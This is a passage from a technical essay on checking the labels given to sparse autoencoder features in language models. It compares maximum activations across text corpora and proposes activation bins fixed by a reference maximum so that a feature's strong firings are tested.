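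All four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) consist of things you can find in a corpus by searching for their names. This doesn't work for deception, because a deceptive answer need not contain the word "deceive", and most passages that do contain it are not deceptive. The rule gives a corpus size for a dictionary as a whole, but a high-level feature in that dictionary could need a much larger corpus.

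### Rare features that are not concepts

The rarest features in a dictionary can be near-duplicates of one another, rather than abstract features that need a larger corpus. In a 2023 replication of Bricken and colleagues' work on a one-layer model, about 60% of the dictionary's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, forming a group clearly separate from the rest. Their encoder weights pointed in nearly the same direction, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. One input made 95% of the group fire at once.

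More than half of this dictionary was therefore close to a single detector repeated many times, and that detector didn't seem to have a meaning that a person could work out from the text. A second dictionary with a different random starting point had a group pointing the same way, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two groups' averages, so the direction wasn't pure chance. Leaving the group out lowered a measure of how well the dictionary preserves the model's predictions by only one point, from 92% to 91%. One suggestion is that these features were dying when training stopped. The share of such features varies a lot between dictionaries. They made up about 7% of one dictionary from Bricken and colleagues, and a later run on a two-layer model had fairly few.

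A minimum number of firings wouldn't remove these near-copies. Late in one training run, most of them fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000, or about 300 to 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, which is above Paulo and colleagues' cutoff of 200. The explainer would get a full set of passages for each feature and write thousands of labels for nearly the same direction. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the rare features' encoder weights before counting them and treating near-copies as one feature.

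Rare features can also be concrete. Templeton and colleagues report one for the chemist Rosalind Franklin, who presumably comes up less often in ordinary text than disagreement or regret. Neuronpedia lists a fairly abstract feature, labeled "levels of impact, difficulty, value", that fires relatively often, on 0.073% of tokens, or about one in 1,400.

Firing rates also depend on training choices. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. These dictionaries use learned cutoffs, and their training penalizes features that fire often. Raising the cutoff makes a feature fire less often without changing the direction it responds to, so the same concept could have quite different counts in two dictionaries.

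### How many tokens public pipelines search

The amount of text used for published labels varies widely. Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, searches 10 million tokens in its example run, and its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, recommends at least that many. SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, searches 2 million tokens when it grades labels, going by the settings on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. For Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the table gives the dates when Google DeepMind announced the dictionaries (Google DeepMind, 2024, 2025), but the passages on Neuronpedia may be newer.

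| Dictionary or pipeline | Date | Text searched | Context length | Tokens | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, 131,072 features | 2025 | RedPajama | 256 | 10 million | 76 |
| Delphi 0.1.3, example run | undated | SmolLM2-135M-10B | 256 | 10 million | varies |
| SAEBench label test, 16,384 features | undated | The Pile | 128 | 2 million | 122 |
| Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia, 16,384 features | July 2024 | The Pile | 128 | 4.7 million | 288 |
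| Gemma Scope 2 (27B) on Neuronpedia, 262,144 features | December 2025 | Chat data | 512 | 122 million | 465 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (4B) on Neuronpedia, 262,144 features | December 2025 | Chat data | 512 | 140 million | 534 |

Older dictionaries on Neuronpedia tend to have budgets of a few million tokens, such as about 4.2 million for one on the small model Pythia-70M and about 2.1 million for one on Gemma 2 2B. Newer budgets are much larger in total. The number of tokens rose 26-fold from Gemma Scope to the 27B version of Gemma Scope 2, but the dictionary grew 16-fold, so the number of tokens per feature rose only from 288 to 465.

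All of these budgets exceed the 28 tokens per feature that the concept rule requires, but that rule counts mentions of any strength. At 465 tokens per feature, a concept at the threshold appears about 465 times. If 2% of its firings are strong, the explainer has about nine strong ones. At 76 tokens per feature, it has one or two. These estimates also assume that the concept is as common in the searched text as in the training text.

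That assumption needs checking for the chat versions of Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on general text and trained them further on conversations, which combined user prompts from two public collections with answers from the Gemma models. Neuronpedia searches data from the same two collections. These data match the later training much better than the Pile would, and a feature for an assistant's own behavior might fire on them. But even 122 million tokens of chat logs may contain very little of the text that usually activates a feature first learned from court judgments or old novels.

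SAEBench also sets a "dead latent threshold" of 15, presumably to skip features with too few firings. That would fit the 15 passages in its explainer prompt. Fifteen firings in 2 million tokens is one in 133,000, so a feature rarer than that would usually be skipped, and the average label score wouldn't reflect it. The definitions of "dead" therefore differ. A feature that fires on one token in 200,000 should fire about 50 times in 10 million tokens and 10 times in 2 million. Templeton and colleagues would call it live, Paulo and colleagues would put it below their cutoff, and SAEBench would probably leave it out.

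### Why a high count is not enough

A count treats every firing as equal. Paulo and colleagues offer a defense of looking at features this way. They argue that because features are so sparse, one could capture most of the variation in a feature's activations by knowing only when it fires and guessing its average strength each time. This doesn't follow from sparsity. If a feature's nonzero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the feature fires rarely, the share of the variance that such a guess captures is

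$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

The firing rate no longer appears in the formula, so the share of variance captured depends on how much the activations differ from one another when the feature fires. With exponential activations, $s$ equals $m$ and the guess captures half of the variance. With uniform activations between 0 and 1 it captures three quarters, and with a heavy enough tail it captures almost nothing. The guess captures more in dictionaries with a learned cutoff, since their activations start well above zero. If the cutoff is as large as the average amount by which activations exceed it, and the excess is exponential, the share rises to 80%. Even then, the remaining 20% is the difference between weak and strong firings, which is what one needs to know about a labeling corpus.

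A low count is informative on its own. If a feature fired three times, the explainer can't have seen more than three examples of it, strong or otherwise, and the researcher needs more text or different text. A high count is much harder to interpret. If a feature fires 200 times and each firing has a 2% chance of being strong, the chance that none is strong is only 2% when the firings are independent, but 45% when they come in groups of five and each group is entirely strong or entirely weak. For the heavy-tailed feature from the earlier example, whose strong share was 0.13%, the chance of no strong firings in 200 is 77% even if they are independent.

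If the corpus lacks the kind of text that activates a feature strongly, even 50,000 firings may not include a strong one. About 70% of the features in the larger Gemma dictionary fired more than 200 times on RedPajama, but we can't tell from the counts how many of those reached their strong range there. The activation values can help. Delphi saves each one with its position in the text, so anyone who has run it to count firings can look up each feature's observed maximum without another search and compare it with the maximum from another corpus.

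## Comparing maximum activations across corpora

Some of the best evidence for comparing a feature's maximum activation across corpora comes from work on neurons done before SAEs became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, and found that the examples that most strongly activate a neuron in one corpus can be very misleading.

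### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a marker token at the start of each sentence, and the researchers used the model's final vector for that token. The vector has 768 entries, or neurons. For each neuron they studied, they sorted the sentences in each corpus by activation and read the top ten.

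On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have labeled the neuron "song meanings" and had no reason to doubt the label.

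To check that such patterns were not imaginary, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of those for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 random draws. Across the four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. The sample is small and may include fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so these are probably 25 sets of sentences, which could come from as few as eight neurons.

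Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked, for each neuron and each pair of corpora, whether the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, even the weakest of one corpus's top ten was stronger than anything in the other corpus. This seems to suggest that the corpora reach different values, although Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the overlap as a sign that the values are similar.

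Two equal samples of the same kind of text would almost never produce such a gap. The ten highest values in the combined samples would all have to come from one sample, which has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 0.2%, if the sentences are independent. The corpora differ in size, but the probability is only about 8% even for the smallest against the largest. Most of the gaps therefore probably come from differences in the kind of text. The overlap figure doesn't measure how wide the gaps are, and many could be narrow.

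Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbors with something in common. This would explain why random directions produced as many patterns as neurons did.

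Some meanings did stay the same across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by activation and checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four corpora.

### How much of this applies to SAE features

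The average of 2.5 patterns is not an estimate for SAE features, because a BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, while an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens and should therefore respond to a narrower subject. Results from Paulo and colleagues support this. Labels for features from an SAE with random weights had a median accuracy of 54% at picking out activating passages, where guessing gives 50%. Labels for trained features in Gemma 2 9B reached 74%, and labels for the same model's neurons reached 59%, counting only the 32 most active neurons at a time. In BERT, by contrast, random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons.

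The two tests are quite different, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked whether ten top sentences shared a pattern, while Paulo and colleagues asked whether a label could predict new passages from the whole range of activations, which is much harder. Paulo and colleagues also worked with individual tokens, whereas the BERT study used one vector per sentence from one layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest repeating the BERT study with token-level vectors and earlier layers.

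Two corpora can still reach the same maximum on an SAE feature with different kinds of passage. The same problem may have occurred in many of the 38% of BERT comparisons with overlapping ranges. Comparing maxima alone would miss the difference, so a researcher also needs to check where the top examples come from.

### Preparing the text

Differences in how the text is prepared can easily be mistaken for differences between corpora. Both corpora should use the same context length, since Paulo and colleagues found that longer contexts alone activated many features that were otherwise inactive. Chat models also use special markers around each turn of a conversation. If the conversations include these markers and the web pages don't, a feature may reach a higher maximum on the conversations just because it responds to the markers. Running the same conversations with and without markers shows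 how much of the difference is due to the format.

Many models also put a special token at the start of every passage, and a researcher should leave out the activations on it. In a model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before this token, so its vector is the same in every passage of both corpora. If a feature's highest activation is on this token, its two observed maxima will be identical, even if the rest of one corpus barely activates it. Paulo and colleagues discard these activations for Gemma because they had heard that Google did not train the SAEs on them. The example command in *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation of their Delphi software, includes a setting to filter them out.

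That command also searches the first 10 million tokens of its dataset. If a dataset is sorted by source, its first 10 million tokens might all come from one source, so it's safer to shuffle the documents first.

### Equal tokens or equal firings

The basic measure is the ratio of the feature's maximum activation in the labeling corpus to its maximum in the comparison text. A low ratio means the label may be wrong, because a feature can fire weakly on one subject and strongly on another. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature from a news classification model fires most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons", but at activations between 1.58 and 2.02 it fires on words such as "troops", "threat" and "states". A corpus without stories about weapons might well produce a label about armed conflict in general.

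Maxima grow with the number of firings, so the ratio of maxima is worth computing twice, once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal numbers of firings. The first ratio shows whether the corpus reaches the strong range as it stands, and the second shows whether the kind of text makes a difference.

Suppose the exponential feature from the earlier example fires 10 times in 10 million tokens of web text and 1,000 times in 10 million tokens of chat. The expected maxima are 2.93 and 7.49, so the web maximum is about 39% of the chat maximum. Ten chat firings drawn at random also have an expected maximum of 2.93, so the difference comes from the number of firings. The researcher can keep using web text but needs more of it.

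She can compute the average over all such draws exactly. She takes the feature's highest activation in each chat document where it fires and sorts these $m$ values from lowest to highest, $x_1$ to $x_m$. If she draws $n$ documents at random, their average maximum is

$$\sum_{j=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, x_j$$

The fraction is the chance that $x_j$ is the highest value drawn, which requires the other $n-1$ documents to come from the $j-1$ ranked below it. Because we take one value per document, a cluster of firings within a document counts only once.

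The two ratios together suggest what to do:

| Ratio with equal tokens | Ratio with equal firings | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 1 | The feature behaves alike in both | Check the sources of the top examples |
| Low | Near 1 | The feature fires too rarely in the labeling corpus | Search more of the same text |
| Low | Low | The labeling corpus has the wrong kind of text | Add text of another kind |
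| Near 1 | Low | Firings are mostly weaker but much more frequent | Make sure the explainer sees the strongest ones |

"Low" can mean below one half, in line with the definition of the strong range, but this threshold is too lenient for SAEs with a learned cutoff. Suppose a feature never fires below 4, and its maximum is 6 in the labeling corpus and 10 in the comparison text. The ratio of 60% looks acceptable, but the corpus covers only 2 of the 6 units that the feature is known to span above the cutoff. Subtracting the cutoff from both maxima before dividing gives a ratio of one third.

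### How far to trust a ratio

One unusual sentence can set the maximum for many features. In the BERT study, the 1% of Quora questions whose vectors lay furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. Leaving out such outliers didn't remove the illusion, but it would clearly change the observed maxima.

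The tenth-highest value, counting one per document, varies much less than the maximum. For 1,000 independent exponential firings, its standard deviation from sample to sample is 0.32, compared with 1.28 for the maximum. But it is only useful when a feature fires in many documents, since with only ten it is the value from the weakest document. It also depends more on how often the feature fires. With 100 firings instead of 1,000 of the same strength, the expected maximum is 69% as high, while the expected tenth-highest value is only 51% as high. Matching the number of firings is therefore even more important when comparing tenth-highest values.

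The bootstrap can put an interval around the ratio. The researcher draws documents with replacement from each corpus, matching its original number of documents, and recomputes the ratio. She repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. She should draw whole documents because the firings within one document are not independent.

Bootstrapping works badly for the maximum. The document with the highest activation appears in about 63% of the redrawn samples, so about 63% of the recomputed maxima equal the original and none is higher. The interval therefore leaves out the possibility that another sample of the same text would have contained a higher activation, which is what the researcher most wants to know. The tenth-highest value can rise or fall, because a redrawn sample may repeat some top documents and omit others. When activations are exponentially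 distributed, its bootstrap spread is about right.

A researcher should also run a control, because a dictionary has thousands of features and some will have low ratios by chance. She can split one corpus at random into two halves and compare them in the same way. If a feature with exponentially distributed activations fires ten times in each half, the first half's maximum has a 12% chance of being less than half of the second's. With 1,000 firings in each half, the chance is 0.2%. If she then compares web text with chat and 12% of the features that fire ten times in each corpus have ratios below one half, she has no evidence that the kind of text matters.

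### Where the strongest examples come from

Another check is to pool equal numbers of tokens from each corpus and record which corpus each feature's top ten examples come from, taking at most one example per document. If all ten come from chat, a search of only web text would have missed all of them.

Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the feature fires in each source. If a feature fires in as many web documents as chat documents, and equally strongly in both, the probability that all ten top examples come from the same source is 0.2%. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, this would still happen by chance for about 32. If instead 90% of the documents in which the feature fires are chats, the probability that all ten top examples are chats is 35%, so such a list shows little beyond the difference in frequency.

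The source check can also reveal the problem with neuron 221, where each corpus suggested a different meaning. If a feature's maxima are close in several sources, its pooled top ten will probably mix them, so the explainer will be given different kinds of passages. But if chats reach an activation of 20 and novels reach 16, the top ten might all be chats, even though the novels are well inside the strong range. To avoid a label that fits only chats, the researcher can give the explainer a few top passages from each source that reaches the strong range.

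Some documents, like the Snoop Dogg question, appear in the top examples of many unrelated features. These are also worth looking for, since they give the explainer little information about any one feature. They may contain garbled text or an unusual format.

### Describing whole datasets by their features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a method that produces most of the data for these comparisons, although they used it to analyze text rather than check labels. They run each document through a language model with an SAE and keep only the highest activation of each feature, which gives a list of 65,536 values per document, one for each feature in their dictionary. A feature's highest value across all documents is its observed maximum in the dataset. The lists also give the tenth-highest value and the source of each top example,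 and a researcher can bootstrap from them without running the model again.

The model that reads the text does not have to be the one that wrote it. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE trained on chat conversations, to read answers from many other models. In one experiment, they compared Grok-4 with nine other recent models on 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. A researcher could compare web pages, chat logs and transcripts of AI agents in the same way. However, a feature that tracks what a model is doing may activate differently when the model only reads about another model doing it.

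However, Jiang and colleagues compared datasets by how often features fire, not by how strongly. For each document they recorded only whether a feature was present, then subtracted its frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other. Suppose a feature fires in 30% of documents in both datasets, but its maximum activation is 3 in one and 30 in the other. The frequency difference is zero, so their method would not pick out this feature, although a label written from the dataset with the lower maximum could easily be wrong. Their results therefore don't establish which kinds of text reach a feature's strong range.

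The method worked fairly well when they tested it on known differences, between film descriptions from different genres and between answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 rated how well the labels of the top five features matched the known difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. However, individual labels could be inaccurate. For an "organized" tone, one top feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". This could be a feature for organized writing in general, with a label that fits only the text used to label it, or a narrow feature that happens to fire on organized answers. Comparing its top examples across several corpora would help to decide between these explanations.

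Jiang and colleagues don't fully trust the existing labels either. When they compared models, they relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences before interpreting them. Their labeling procedure shows a language model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. For the exponential feature described earlier, ten random firings would include a strong one only 21% of the time, so relabeling this way may not fix the problem even if the text is suitable.

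### Evidence that the choice of corpus matters little

Paulo and colleagues found that labels from different corpora score about equally well, which seems to undermine the case for comparing corpora. They labeled features in the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary using text from RedPajama and from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. They scored the labels on detection, the usual test of picking out activating passages, and with an embedding score, which measures how well a numerical comparison of label and passage separates activating passages from the rest. The table gives median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

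| Source of the labels | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |
| The Pile | 0.76 (0.67–0.85) | 0.69 (0.57–0.80) |
| Random label | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

They conclude that using the SAE's own training data makes little difference. This is believable for common features. A feature that fires thousands of times in each corpus has many chances to reach its strong range in both, and a typical label from either corpus is clearly better than a random one.

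The comparison is much less useful for rare features, because most of them can't be included. Features that never fired on RedPajama have no labels to score, and many of those that fired 200 times or fewer can't supply the 140 passages needed for labeling and scoring. Paulo and colleagues limit their conclusion to active features, which leaves out features that fire on the Pile but never fire on RedPajama, the clearest case of the corpus making a difference.

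The median can also change little when a substantial minority of labels are bad. Suppose that one in ten of the Pile labels, spread evenly over the range of scores, dropped to the level of a random label and the rest stayed the same. The median detection score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.74, the same drop that Paulo and colleagues observed. The lower quartile would fall from 0.67 to around 0.64 and the upper quartile would barely move, which is also close to the RedPajama figures. A small decline among the weaker labels would produce the same numbers, so they aren't evidence that one label in ten failed, but they don't rule it out either.

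The most serious problem is that each set of labels was probably scored on passages from its own corpus, so the test could not detect a label that describes only weak activations. Delphi's documentation describes a single store of activations that the software splits into examples for writing labels and examples for scoring them. The documentation covers the current version and the paper used an older one, but the paper describes no scoring across corpora. Drawing ten test passages from each tenth of the activation distribution, as Paulo and colleagues did, wouldn't expose such a label, because the top tenth would still contain only the strongest activations found in RedPajama. For neuron 221, "song meanings" on Quora and "dated events" on Wikipedia might score equally well.

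A better test would score both sets of labels on both corpora. If the RedPajama labels do as well on Pile passages as the Pile labels, the choice of corpus doesn't matter for those features. If they do worse, the researcher can check whether the loss is concentrated in the strong range. She should report separately on features whose RedPajama maximum is less than half their Pile maximum, since an average over the whole dictionary could hide their results. The test would also show whether a low ratio of maxima predicts a bad label. That seems likely, but a feature that fires on the same subject both weakly and strongly could have a very low ratio and a good label.

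## What experiments on activation levels show about labels

Writing a label from a feature's weak firings alone does more harm when its strong firings are about a different subject. Experiments that sort the firings by strength and check a label against each level give some idea of how often this happens.

### Anthropic's specificity test

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested four Claude 3 Sonnet features, labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "popular tourist attractions" and "transit infrastructure". For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the label fitted the text.

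| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage only vaguely, or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the highlighted text, or to the text around it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. But the weak activations often had some connection to the label. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A corpus that never mentioned the bridge could therefore produce the label "tourist attractions and monuments". That label would seem plausible, particularly since one of the other three features does respond to tourist attractions.

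Labels fit well at the highest activation levels partly because researchers usually write them from the strongest examples. The decline in fit at lower levels is more informative, but it comes from only four features, which Templeton and colleagues chose for their straightforward meanings and don't present as typical of the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar decline in 2023 for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters alone. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, compared with 98% at activations above 5. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, so it was still about 190 times more common at the weakest activations than in ordinary text. But only about ten of every 40 weak examples would be in Arabic, so an explainer given such a sample might well produce a broader label.

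### Whether weak firings matter

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why weak firings fit a feature's label poorly. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or features that point in partly overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations.

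If weak firings are uncertain or marginal cases of a feature's concept, a label written from them will probably be too vague but still related to the concept. If they come from interference, the label could describe something unrelated.

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weakest firings. Setting small activations to zero can improve the fit without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, and the largest activations affect the model most. These are good reasons to ignore very weak firings, but not to ignore everything below the strong range.

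The exponential feature from the earlier examples shows the difference. Its activations average 1 and its reference maximum is 7.49. Dropping every firing below 0.5 removes 39% of the firings but only 1.4% of the total squared activation, which roughly determines the reconstruction error. The strong range, which starts at 3.74, contains 28% of the squared activation and 11% of the unsquared activation. Most of the feature's activity is between 0.5 and 3.74, where activations are neither negligible nor strong.

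These mid-range activations can also affect what the model does. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature in a one-layer model, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text even where the feature had been active at about half its maximum, although the effect was larger near the top. In a larger model, a later layer can add up several features and respond to the total, so a weak activation could change its response. Templeton and colleagues tested how their features influence Claude's behavior, but they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, so that test provides little evidence about the effects of its weak activations.

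### Labels from top, random and stratified examples

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples changes the label. For more than 500 features, they wrote labels from the top examples, from random examples and from examples stratified by activation decile (ten slices with equal numbers of firings). They then scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not.

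The table gives the median scores. Fuzzing is a version of detection in which the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified by decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that did, especially in the lower deciles. The other labels also did worse on weak activations, but by a smaller margin. The labels from top examples had higher embedding scores.

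The medians are close, but individual labels can differ a lot. For one feature, the top examples gave a label about buffers (things that separate or protect), with a detection score of 0.74. The label from the whole distribution also included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For another feature, the top examples gave a clear label about food and eating, which scored 0.89. Random examples gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

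The scoring favors labels that cover weak firings. For the exponential feature, the lower nine of the ten deciles all lie below 2.30, or 31% of the reference maximum, and only about 2.4 of the 100 activating passages would be in the strong range. A label that failed on all of those would lose only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy over the 200 passages. So the two-point advantage in detection doesn't show that stratified examples lead to labels that describe strong firings better.

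Paulo and colleagues had good reason to test the whole distribution, because scoring the labels only on top examples would not have shown how much the narrow labels missed. But a single average over equal-sized deciles hides the opposite failure, a label that fits the many weak firings but misses the few strong ones.

Decile sampling can also give the explainer too few strong examples, even when the corpus has plenty. If the explainer gets 40 passages, four from each decile, only the four from the top decile can be strong. For the exponential feature, about a quarter of the firings in that decile are strong, so the explainer has a 34% chance of getting no strong examples.

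### Every corpus has a top decile

A more serious problem is that the top decile is only the strongest tenth of the corpus's own firings, which may all be weak.

Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a collection of chat logs and 1,000 times in an encyclopedia. Its activations are exponentially distributed in both, with a mean of 1 in the chat logs and 0.3 in the encyclopedia. The reference pool resembles the chat logs, so the reference maximum is again 7.49. The table shows where some of the deciles fall, using the expected maximum as the upper end of the top decile.

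| Decile | Activations in the chat logs | Activations in the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0–0.11 | 0–0.03 |
| Sixth | 0.69–0.92 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Ninth | 1.61–2.30 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Strongest | 2.30–7.49 | 0.69–2.25 |

The encyclopedia's top decile runs from about the median of the chat logs to just below their top decile. Half of the passages in that decile are below 0.90, which would put them in the sixth decile of the chat logs. A researcher who gave the explainer four passages from each decile of the encyclopedia would believe she had covered the feature's full range, although the strongest passage would reach about 30% of the reference maximum.

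Random sampling from the encyclopedia leaves the same gap, as does adding more top examples from the same text. Intervals of equal width also leave it if they end at the corpus's own maximum. Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activations into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum, so that the one person rating the features would see more than the top examples. This spreads the examples well over the observed range, but the top interval always contains the activation that set the maximum, so an example there doesn't show that the corpus reaches the feature's strong range.

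A researcher who notices that such a label is poor may also blame the wrong part of the pipeline. Kim and colleagues sort features into five categories, with one for good explanations, two for failures of the SAE and two for failures of the explainer. None covers failures caused by unsuitable text. A feature that fires weakly on many unrelated subjects would probably end up under "Noisy Activation", which counts as a failure of the SAE, even if its strong firings would have made sense.

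### Why the score stays high

The score has the same problem as the deciles if the test passages come from the labeling corpus. Let $g(a)$ be the share of the corpus's firings at activation level $a$, and $c(a)$ the chance that the scorer correctly recognizes a passage at that level. The average score on activating passages is then

$$S = \sum_a g(a)\,c(a)$$

In the encyclopedia, $g(a)$ is zero at every level above the observed maximum, so $S$ does not depend on whether the label is right about the feature's stronger firings. Drawing more test passages from the same corpus only makes the estimate of $S$ more precise.

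The non-activating passages don't help much either. Paulo and colleagues note that randomly chosen ones are very diverse and seldom contain the same token in a different context. A label that gets the general subject of the weak firings right can be enough to rule out nearly all of them.

Averaging over many features can hide the problem further. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features of the small model Pythia-160M on the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the scores of individual features were not consistent across corpora. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between features that persist across corpora, was only 0.15. The researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor.

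Much of this inconsistency seems to come from sampling noise rather than the choice of corpus, since the figure was 0.18 when the corpus stayed the same and only the randomly drawn examples changed. The result still shows that a stable average is little evidence about any one feature. Comparing the wording of the labels is no substitute for scoring them, because van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores varied substantially.

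### Bins fixed by the reference maximum

The remedy is to set the bins using a reference maximum from outside the labeling corpus. A researcher divides the range below that maximum into bins of equal width and counts how many firings from the labeling corpus fall into each. With four bins, the upper two make up the strong range.

The table shows the expected counts for the feature in the previous example. The last column is for a much smaller sample of the chat logs, in which the feature fires only ten times.

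| Activation | Share of reference maximum | Chat logs, 1,000 firings | Encyclopedia, 1,000 firings | Chat logs, 10 firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.87 | Up to 25% | 846 | 998 | 8.5 |
| 1.87–3.74 | 25–50% | 130 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3.74–5.61 | 50–75% | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Above 5.61 | Over 75% | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

The upper two bins are empty for the encyclopedia, which does not show up in deciles. The researcher should report the empty bins rather than fill them with the next strongest passages. She can look for other text or construct inputs that reach the missing levels, but until she does, she has no evidence for the label there.

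She can't tell from an empty bin alone whether the corpus is too small or has the wrong kind of text. The small chat sample has a 79% chance of containing no strong firings, even though its text is suitable. If its firings are independent and have the same distribution as the reference pool, she needs about 125 of them to bring the chance of an empty strong range down to 5%, and about 820 for the top bin alone. With 1,000 firings and no strong ones, the encyclopedia almost certainly has the wrong kind of text. This assumes that each document counts only once, as it does when comparing maxima.

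If the SAE has a learned cutoff, the lowest bin should start there, because otherwise it may be empty for every corpus. The top bin should have no upper limit, since the reference maximum is only a lower bound on the feature's true maximum. One odd passage in the reference pool can raise the reference maximum so far that the top bin is empty for every ordinary corpus. Before relying on the bins, the researcher should read the passage that set the maximum and check that activations on other passages come reasonably close to it.

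When the bins contain enough passages, she can give the explainer an equal number from each. With ten per bin, half of a 40-passage prompt would be strong examples, compared with about one passage in 40 under decile sampling. Heavily overrepresenting the rare strong firings helps in finding what they have in common, but it also uses them up quickly. The larger chat sample has only about four firings in the top bin, and some of those must be kept for the scorer.

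Scores are also more useful when reported by bin. Suppose a label from the encyclopedia gets 90% of the activating passages right in each of the lower two bins. The ordinary score on those passages is 90%. If all four bins count equally, the lower two contribute 45 percentage points and the untested upper two could add 0 to 50, so the score is between 45% and 95%. The label may still be right, since weak firings often relate to the same concept as strong ones, but the ordinary score doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

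van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for published scores that includes the name, size and domain of the corpus, the number of examples and how the researchers selected them. The counts per reference bin would be a useful addition. "Ten examples from each decile" describes the encyclopedia and the chat logs equally well, while the counts show that only the chat logs contain strong firings.

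## Testing a feature with purpose-built inputs

A researcher who finds the upper bins empty can try to make inputs that fill them. As with a second corpus, a single much stronger activation shows that the labeling corpus didn't reach the feature's strong range. A failed attempt shows little, because she may not have thought of the right passage.

The size of the gap between the input's activation and the corpus maximum also matters. If the corpus maximum is 7, an input that reaches 7.5 is unremarkable, because another sample of the same kind of text might easily have gone that high. An input that reaches above 14 is more serious, because if natural text can also reach that level, the corpus never entered the strong range. The researcher still has to find out whether natural text can reach it, and whether a larger corpus of the same kind would have been enough.

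### Trying every token in the vocabulary

The simplest inputs are single tokens in a fixed template. In a method they call short-context probing, Liu and colleagues put each token of the model's vocabulary into the same gap, for instance after "The", and record the feature's activation. Their first scan used a shorter template, with only the special token that opens a passage before the gap. For Gemma 2 2B, this required 255,994 inputs of two tokens each, or about 512,000 tokens. That is roughly a ninth as many as Neuronpedia searches through for the same dictionaries, and one scan covers every feature.

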